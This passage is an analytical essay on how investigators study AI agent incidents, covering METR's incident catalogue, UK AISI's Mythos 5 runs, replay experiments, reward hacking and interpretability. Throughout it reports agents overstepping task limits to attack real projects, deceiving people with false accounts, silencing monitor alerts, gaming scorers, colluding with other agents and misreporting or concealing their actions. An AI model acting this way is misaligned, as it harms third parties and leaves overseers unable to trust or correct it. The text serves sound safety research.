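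An agent's reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. In its September safety overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. It added that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions overall. According to the system card for the next version, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at such evasion in some tests and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If so, investigators will need to rely more on records of what the agent did.

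### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR tries to compare cases like these on one scale. It began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The catalogue lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

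METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active human investigation or shutdown.

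Separate scores are useful because a model can exceed its instructions without hiding it from the user. OpenAI's long-running model went well beyond its instructions when it disguised an access key, but it told the user what it had done. Astra would score on both scales for its change of 6 October, because it removed a safeguard and then denied doing so.

Of the 44 incidents in METR's collection, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The October cases, which are not in the collection, weaken that conclusion because an agent silenced a monitor's alerts, although its transcript survived and recorded the act.

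The sources of the 44 cases make the totals hard to interpret:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases that METR took from developers. This reflects how much detail Anthropic puts into its safety reports, and doesn't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. Google and Meta supplied no public cases, though some of the anonymous cases may be theirs. METR also selected its own 18 cases from more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating, keeping those that seemed most interesting on a quick review.

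A smaller problem is that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents within each tier, including seven of its own. METR also had little information about many of the public cases because developers had described them only briefly.

METR acknowledges that far worse incidents may be missing because companies did not report them or never noticed them. The incident with the message-writing agents on the German wiki shows how one can go unreported. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Anyone compiling a catalogue from OpenAI's own publications during those weeks would have missed it.

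The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it. OpenAI's earlier monitor provides something closer to a rate, with about 1,000 moderate alerts among tens of millions of runs. But the alerts include only what the monitor detected, and outsiders can't estimate what it missed.

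## Repeating an incident under controlled conditions

To learn what would have stopped an agent, investigators have to put the model back in the same situation many times. A catalogue of incidents or a monitor's alerts cannot show this, and even a complete transcript records only one of the things the model might have done. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, stopped when it recognised a real company, but it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

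Anthropic isn't sure how bad that figure is. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, half of its runs would end within about 120 actions. But a model that has decided to continue once may keep making the same decision, in which case some runs would never stop.

Investigators can rerun a scenario from the beginning or from somewhere in the middle. Starting from the beginning shows how often the harm occurs over the whole task, but a single run can take more than a day and may never reach the relevant moment. To start in the middle, they load the original transcript up to a chosen point, change one thing and let the model continue. This is much faster, so they can repeat it often enough to see whether the change matters. But the result applies only to runs that have reached that point. If one fresh run in five comes close to an attack, and the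 model attacks in 80% of replays from there, the attack rate for the whole task is 16%.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In late July, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later.

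An agent running on Mythos 5 wrote a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub and asked its maintainer to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers and created several false identities to press for approval. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used another false account to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the change.

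The agent also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
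| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had given the models the same kind of challenge repeatedly, so it already had something close to a fresh-start experiment. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%.

Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs might have gone differently if that agent had left nothing behind.

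The instructions also varied by accident. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Investigators would have to vary these factors deliberately to separate their effects.

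### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic had already done this for its own incidents in September. It resumed the transcripts at chosen points, with another Claude model inventing the replies to the agent's commands where a replay lasted several turns. For Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package, and for the internal research model, the most informative changes were these:

| Model | Change | Result |
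|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the network was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went out of bounds as often as before (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
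| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stopped in 0%, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Research model | Permission to quit if the environment had failed | Quit in 100% within four turns of losing its target |

The last result is the most useful to people who design tests. The research model searched for other machines after its target shut down, and it had no approved way to give up. When it was given one, it gave up every time. But when Anthropic resumed the transcript from a later point, where the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

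The reminder's fading effect suggests that an agent's recent actions make it more likely to continue on the same course. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in all three incidents it studied closely. It also makes replays harder to interpret, because many begin with a long record of the agent already doing something wrong. A model might behave badly from that point but rarely reach it on its own.

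Editing a model's reasoning can also change its behavior regardless of what the added text says. When Anthropic inserted a neutral sentence into the research model's reasoning, the share of replays in which it stopped rose from 5.5% to 14%. The statement that the situation was real clearly had a much larger effect, but an experiment without the neutral sentence for comparison would have slightly overstated it. Anthropic also used language models to classify the outcomes, and trusts differences between conditions more than the individual percentages.

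### Telling the agent that its target was a real person

Anthropic and AISI shared their findings while re-examining the July incident, then published separate studies on 23 October. AISI's study tested more directly whether Mythos 5 would continue its attack once it had information identifying its target.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a run with a summary when the run gets too long for the model to read in full. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering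 its commands, or stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and it attacked in three of 25 replays (12%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

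Those three are partly excusable because the new section contradicted the rest of the summary, which described an attack in progress, and the agent puzzled over the conflict in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that such limits normally come from the user or the standing instructions. It is hard to excuse the replays with 16 additions in the same way, because the same model, reading the same summary, could say that the attack was wrong when asked.

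Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. The six included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so the problem isn't confined to Anthropic's models. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The gap may exist because alignment training carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but AISI would need details of the training to test this.

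Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking replays contained any explicit thought about harm. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it gave bad reasons for doubting this more often than any other model. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human developer who uses Claude would have the same file.

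The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a true conclusion is easier to support with valid arguments. The attacks that the model continued against its own stated judgement are better evidence of motivated reasoning.

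Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's October study, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 looks much more unusual in these results than in AISI's, most likely because the two teams resumed the run at different moments. AISI's summary described an attack that was about to happen, while Anthropic measured whether a model would start one. A model that would never have thought of the attack may still finish it, which fits the momentum Anthropic found in September.

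The other three models were probably also reading a history that Mythos 5 had written. On their own, some might have found the flag by then or made a different mistake. Their low figures show that they seldom took up this plan, but only a fresh run could show what they would have done instead.

### Better training or better guessing

Newer models have generally behaved better in these tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) compared the company's models in a full simulation of a hacking task that they could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's October replays, Opus 5.5 never attacked.

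XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Opus 5.5 behaved well. Anthropic suggested in September that changes to its training were partly responsible. It had some evidence for this, because models that received more alignment training showed less biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept separate. AISI thinks that Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues base this on reading its reasoning by hand, and models that voice such suspicions generally do not attack. Both explanations can be true, and how much each contributed matters a great deal for predicting what Opus 5.5 would do outside a test.

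Suspicion can also make an agent more likely to take harmful actions in a replay. An agent that thinks somebody is judging its conduct has a reason to behave, but one that only thinks its surroundings are fake has a reason to go ahead, because it believes nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The same statement was a bad excuse in July, so investigators cannot easily use a replay to distinguish a careless model from a perceptive one.

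AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative. But AISI recommends that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real. This is sensible because Mythos 5 said that nothing was real in July while it was deceiving a real person, and some models have said it during ordinary use.

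AISI did include Astra in a broader fresh-start test, with eight recent models and 100 different simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a hacking challenge and an opportunity to attack somebody unrelated to the challenge. Varying the scenarios is better than replaying one transcript, since a model's behaviour toward one maintainer on one website could be due to details specific to that case. Several models other than Mythos 5 carried out the same sort of attack.

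Investigators can run these tests only on models they can access. OpenAI had locked the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* shows that access can also depend on a developer's goodwill. AISI was, however, able to include Mythos 5.1 in its October experiments.

### What OpenAI's safeguards would have done in July

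OpenAI gathered some of its evidence about the causes of the Hugging Face attack without rerunning the incident. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved make up 22% of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. OpenAI had set those allowances itself, so this comes fairly close to an experiment, although agents with larger allowances also had more time to come across the board. OpenAI could test how much the unsolved tasks mattered by running a similar model on only the other 700 tasks, in a sealed environment, and counting how many agents looked for a way out.

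The experiments OpenAI did run concern its commercial safeguards. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI normally tests research models with short, generic instructions. When it used the harness and standing instructions that customers get, the rate of attacks could fall by more than 99%. OpenAI attributes this drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another, so it may have tested both.

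OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. It gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best result instead of the usual one. It also doesn't name the model it tested. If that model was less persistent than the locked research model, the same instructions might have had much less effect on the July agents.

A hundredfold drop would still be impressive, but large tests could still produce many attacks. If the safeguards cut the share of agents that attack outside infrastructure from half to one in 200, then 100 of 20,000 agents would still do so. In July, one agent's request for help grew into a message board that drew in more than a thousand agents, so reducing the number of agents that start incidents may not reduce the harm in proportion.

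OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they take effect. When OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the July attack, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls this result preliminary as well. It can't tell from a stored transcript what the agents would have done after the first refusal, and these agents were very good at finding workarounds. But an early block might have prevented most of what followed, in which case the share of flagged actions understates the benefit. OpenAI would have to run live agents against the reviewer to find out.

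A third claim, from OpenAI, is that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is easier to accept than the first two claims, because the benchmark consists of writing attacks and the classifiers almost certainly would have flagged it. But it is less informative, because they would have flagged an agent that stuck to its task just as readily. For the same reason, they could not have been left on during a test of this kind.

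Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated any of these tests. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 is better supported, because AISI ran its own experiments on the July incident and also found the model unusually willing to attack.

Anthropic also reported in September that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. It said the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it had studied in depth, and the automatic safety check in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. In October it said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's case, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

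Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has made it better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. A monitor designed after an incident ought to catch that incident, and a monitor that flagged every action would catch it too. A fairer test would settle the monitor's design first, run it on incidents discovered later, and count its false alarms on ordinary work.

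The 20 September incident was an unplanned test of this sort for OpenAI. The monitoring worked but the automatic stop failed, and running old transcripts through the monitor would not have exposed that fault.

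## Training records and model internals as evidence of cause

Replays can show which details of a situation lead a model to attack, but not why they have that effect. Mythos 5 usually stopped if it had just read a reminder of the task's limits, and a tester can use that finding without knowing why the reminder worked. But a developer that wants its next model to stop without a reminder has to know what in Mythos 5 or its training made the reminder necessary.

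A factor is a cause if changing it would have changed what the agent did, and an attack can have several causes. OpenAI's agents might not have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been possible, or if they had never learned in training to work around obstacles.

### Cheating that earned a reward

Reward hacking is much older than today's agents. OpenAI cites a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

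In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scorer misses a shortcut, training strengthens the shortcut just as it would honest work.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had AI monitors search millions of past runs, including some that trained the internal research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs with its own version's. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the hidden copy, used this to access the code, and pasted it into its answer. It briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine," and the scorer gave it a high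 reward.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a habit could spread. Suppose honest work passes the task 10% of the time, the shortcut always passes, and the agent tries the shortcut once in 100 attempts. In 1,000 attempts there would be 99 honest passes and 10 dishonest ones, so the shortcut would make up about 9% of the rewarded attempts. If each new version of the model copied the mix of rewarded attempts from the version before, the next three versions would use the shortcut about 9%, 50% and 91% of the time. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but in the same direction until somebody fixes the flaw or penalises the shortcut.

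In another training task, described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its update time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time directly. It too received a reward.

The model probably learned a worse lesson from this second task, because the task was broken and could not be solved honestly. Every rewarded attempt at such a task involves going out of bounds, whereas honest attempts at a solvable task can also earn reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix broken tasks but cannot guarantee that every problem in a large training run has a proper solution.

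Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the internal research model. Most of it was simple, such as finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. For one of those runs, OpenAI also charted how often agents probed systems outside their task, and this rose too. Agents probed these systems most often when a tool or connection they expected was missing.

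The overall rate of unsanctioned messages, by contrast, stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply from a low level. OpenAI thinks these messages began because it trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and the habit carried over to tasks where the tool was off. Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone, and started using the same system to collaborate.

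### What would show that training was the cause

The trends fit the theory that training taught the model to behave as it did in July, but also fit other explanations. OpenAI writes only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed".

A model usually becomes more capable during training, so it will find more openings even if nobody rewards it for looking. From May onwards, agents could also read each other's tips on the message board, so later agents had help that earlier ones lacked. OpenAI also tuned its monitors to recognise what happened in July. If the later training runs resembled July more closely, the monitors would have caught a larger share of their misbehaviour.

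OpenAI also started from a model that had attacked somebody and worked backwards to look for a cause. The same search on a comparable model that had not attacked anyone might find a similar rise, in which case the rise would explain very little. The escape of 20 September also fits the theory poorly, since OpenAI says the rewards in that run already penalised the behaviour.

Anthropic searched its own training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning in its incidents. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly reward biased reasoning, and says it could not identify a single root cause. The rate would also stay flat if the model had learned the habit earlier and reinforcement learning had failed to remove it.

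An experiment could separate these explanations. OpenAI would take a saved copy of the model from before the cheating rose and train it again in two ways. One copy would train on the original, flawed tasks, and the other on the same tasks with the flaws repaired and no reward for cheating. OpenAI would then give both copies the same ExploitGym tasks in a sealed environment with an imitation package store, and count how many agents attacked the store. It would need to train several copies each way, since training twice on identical tasks can produce somewhat different models.

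Rewarded cheating was a cause if the repaired training sharply reduced the attacks, but not if both kinds of copy attacked equally often, however steeply the charts rose. Testing each copy separately on solvable and unsolved tasks would also show whether bad training and impossible tasks are each dangerous alone or only together. Repeating a frontier training run would be very expensive, but a smaller model or a short stretch of training might be enough.

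Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI has, by showing that extra alignment training reduces biased reasoning. This is causal evidence only about a remedy, and a remedy can work even if its absence did not cause the original problem.

### Impossible tasks

METR explains that ExploitGym's designers did not mean to include impossible tasks, but that it is not always easy to tell whether a bug can be exploited. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible, which is higher than the 22% (198 of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved.

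These figures are hard to reconcile. If 30–40% of the 898 tasks are impossible, or roughly 270 to 360, OpenAI's models must have given correct answers to at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. The number would be higher if some of the 198 unsolved tasks are possible but very hard. Such answers could have passed because OpenAI's scorer checked the flag but not how the agent got it. The designers' estimate may be too high. If it is about right, though, some of the passes OpenAI recorded on this benchmark were reward hacks, and a task that a model has "solved" may still be impossible to solve honestly.

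The link between unsolved tasks and the message board is very strong. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks in total, including at most about 15 of the 700 that some model had already solved.

However, an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent with an unsolvable task can keep going until its budget runs out, which gives it much more time to come across a message board. As with the agents that had larger reasoning budgets, this extra time may explain part of the link, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much.

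Testers could find out by giving some agents one solvable task after another until they had worked as long as the agents with unsolved tasks. If the agents with solvable tasks hardly ever looked for a way out, time alone would not explain the difference.

Giving agents a way to give up would probably help, as it did in Anthropic's replays. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. That should weaken the lesson agents learned from tasks like the one with the fixed posting time, provided the graders can distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by declaring hard tasks broken.

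### When written reasoning is evidence of motive

Training records can explain why a model might be inclined to cheat. The chain of thought is usually the best evidence of what a particular agent was trying to do. It is most convincing when it comes before the action, predicts its details and makes the agent look worse.

One such case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In akulakov's retelling, *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, an early version of the model made an overly broad database query and accidentally retrieved the answer to a restricted question. It submitted the answer without reporting the accident and deliberately widened the confidence interval (the range meant to contain the true value), reasoning that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight". secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* lists the case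 among METR's 44 incidents.

A reader who saw only the submitted answer would take the wide interval for ordinary caution. The interval looks like evidence of a cover-up when read alongside the reasoning, because it's hard to see why a model would write that sentence there unless it was trying to make the answer look plausible.

Investigators can also find a possible trigger in an agent's reasoning and test it. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents adopting each other's goals. The order of events supports that interpretation, and investigators could test it by replaying the run without the second agent's message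 if OpenAI ever unlocks the model.

An agent's excuses for its actions deserve less trust. Mythos 5 wrote throughout its incident that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic initially accepted this. To check the claim, Anthropic later stopped the transcript at many points, inserted a human question about whether the agent's actions might affect real systems, and collected many answers at each point.

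Shortly after the agent committed to uploading its malicious package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the agent published the package. After the run's second compaction, it rose to about 40%. The agent's internet access had not changed, but the model was now reading a summary of its earlier work instead of the full history, which suggests that much of its certainty came from the long history of its own statements.

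Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read, against 13% otherwise. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic concludes that at least one of the model's two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what it believed. This assumes the model had a settled belief. It may instead have worked out each answer when asked, based on whatever it had just read. In that case neither answer was a lie, but neither is much evidence of the model's motive.

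A model's admission that it reasoned badly can be as unreliable as a denial. Anthropic's internal research model conceded in every answer that its reasoning had been at least partly biased. But it had been told in the question that it was accepting evidence of a simulation and explaining away evidence that the environment was real, and then asked whether that was biased. Models often agree when asked a leading question. In 28% of answers, the model also changed its mind about the environment, which is more informative because it had not been asked to do so.

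### Reasoning that is becoming harder to use

Researchers have long known that a chain of thought can leave out some of what a model is thinking. Anthropic cites its own tests of Mythos 5 and work by Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence of this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

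OpenAI measures "monitorability", the extent to which a model's reasoning contains evidence of its misbehaviour. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI tested this both under ordinary conditions and when the model had been given an incentive to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card describes "a substantial decrease" from earlier models, with Astra scoring below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

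Forkast reports a related change in chain-of-thought controllability (how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request), which rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Forkast calls this an improvement, and it may be one for a user who wants the reasoning in a certain form. But it makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence for an investigator, because Astra could fake its reasoning more easily than Sol could. The figure doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted.

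OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, investigators could still expect to learn a lot from the transcript of a long attack, which needs plenty of reasoning, and less from that of a brief act such as removing a monitor.

Astra's design may be partly responsible for the drop in monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before producing any text. The experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry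 standard. Astra differs from Sol in more than its architecture, so attributing the drop to the loops would require comparing otherwise similar models.

### How researchers read activations

If the text is ambiguous, a developer can look at the model's activations. Nobody can interpret the raw numbers, so researchers look for patterns in them that accompany a particular idea.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Mythos Preview card, describes how Anthropic recorded the model's activations while it read stories about characters with different emotions. Comparing the recordings gives a direction for each emotion in the space of possible activations. Researchers can then measure how far any new activation points in that direction.

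Anthropic's template lens, or T-lens, averages a model's activations just before a given word, such as "perhaps", across a large collection of text. If an activation in a transcript closely resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing something like doubt, even if the word never appears.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a paragraph describing a model's activations. The paragraph is much easier to read than a list of scores, but an NLA can confabulate, writing plausible details that the activations do not contain.

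Anthropic used such methods to investigate cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one case, an agent designed an exploit that would erase itself afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes Anthropic's finding that patterns related to strategic manipulation became active as the agent ran its cleanup commands, and that the activation reading described the commands as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This adds to the evidence in the transcript, because programmers routinely delete temporary files and the commands alone could be innocent.

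*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic concludes from similar patterns that the early versions were aware of their deception "even where model outputs and reasoning text left this ambiguous". In the widened-interval case, the written reasoning had already revealed the motive, so activations could do little more than confirm it. Such cover-ups occurred in less than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final version.

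"Aware" is a strong word for what these tools measure. A pattern associated with concealment might become active whenever the text concerns something that looks like concealment, even if the model is only considering how its actions might appear. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it recurs across many positions in the text. This protects against one-off confabulation, but a pattern that responds only to the subject of the text could also recur.

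A better test is steering, in which researchers add or suppress a pattern in the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with the emotion patterns and found that positive emotions made destructive actions more common and negative ones less common. To test a concealment pattern, researchers would suppress it during a cleanup and see whether the agent left the evidence in place. They would also want to know how often the pattern appears when an agent deletes files for honest reasons.

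### Did Mythos 5 know the internet was real?

Anthropic's most detailed use of these tools on a real incident was its investigation of the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic could not tell from the text alone whether the model believed its claim that the internet was simulated. It had written in the Mythos 5 system card that its interpretability work indicates that the model knows its reckless actions are "transgressive" while it takes them, but its conclusion about this incident is much weaker.

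Anthropic used the T-lens to look for internal patterns corresponding to words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", in sentences that called the environment simulated without hedging. These patterns were elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The difference suggests unspoken doubt, but it is small, and neighbouring positions in the same sentence are not independent evidence.

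The agent explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only cases in which the surrounding text contained no doubts about the simulation and did not include the word "real", because the NLA might otherwise have been repeating that text. In one example, the agent wrote that it was at a simulated online checkout, while the NLA described a real checkout page with a button to pay one dollar.

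But "real" can also mean that a page loaded rather than returned an error, and even an agent that is sure it is in a simulation has to keep track of which pages work. Anthropic could check this by running the NLA on a model that knows its environment is simulated. If "real" appeared in 19% of those descriptions too, the finding would be much weaker.

Anthropic also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had told a questioner that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA described the model as rationalising. A description counted only if it recurred in at least three of five readings of the same answer and covered at least ten tokens. Anthropic cautions that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

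It tried to rule this out for the internal research model, which often said it would not attack a real target and then carried on with its task anyway. The NLA found rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right kind of comparison, but the second group may have been small. If it was the 15 other answers in which the model had said it would not proceed, it would contain no signs of rationalisation about half the time even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

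The readings do agree with other evidence. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the same outputs as real, and the model changed its answers according to who would read them. Anthropic calls the activation results inconclusive on their own and says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with them. Written reasoning misled Anthropic in July, but this ranking still makes sense as long as researchers test what the model writes, because they know many of the ways a written excuse can mislead and far fewer of the ways an NLA can.

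### Which records outsiders have seen

Outsiders have had much better access to written reasoning than to anything else. METR read the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's agents and included more than 100 excerpts in its private report, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty verbatim. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the agent's reasoning or test other explanations against the same text.

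Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of its claims about training. METR's investigation did not cover training, and the public has only OpenAI's charts and a few examples. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, so METR may be able to examine Anthropic's search for a cause in training.

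Activations are the least accessible evidence. A reader of the Mythos 5 transcript cannot recompute them without the model's weights, so the T-lens and NLA figures depend on Anthropic's own analysis. OpenAI's two August reports rely on transcripts and training runs and include no activation readings for the July attack. In its pilot study, METR could use four developers' internal models, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it also received non-public information, such as how the companies use those models. But to test a claim about a model's activations, an investigator also needs permission to run tools on the weights.

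## Who may investigate, what they may publish and when victims are told

No law required OpenAI to let anyone into its offices. METR's investigators could enter only because the company had invited them, which put OpenAI in a strong position to set the terms. METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The terms at OpenAI

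The agreement covered events from 26 June to 13 July and let METR investigate seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was worth asking because so many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from OpenAI's model to a benchmark made by others.

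METR lists what it had agreed to leave alone:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it;
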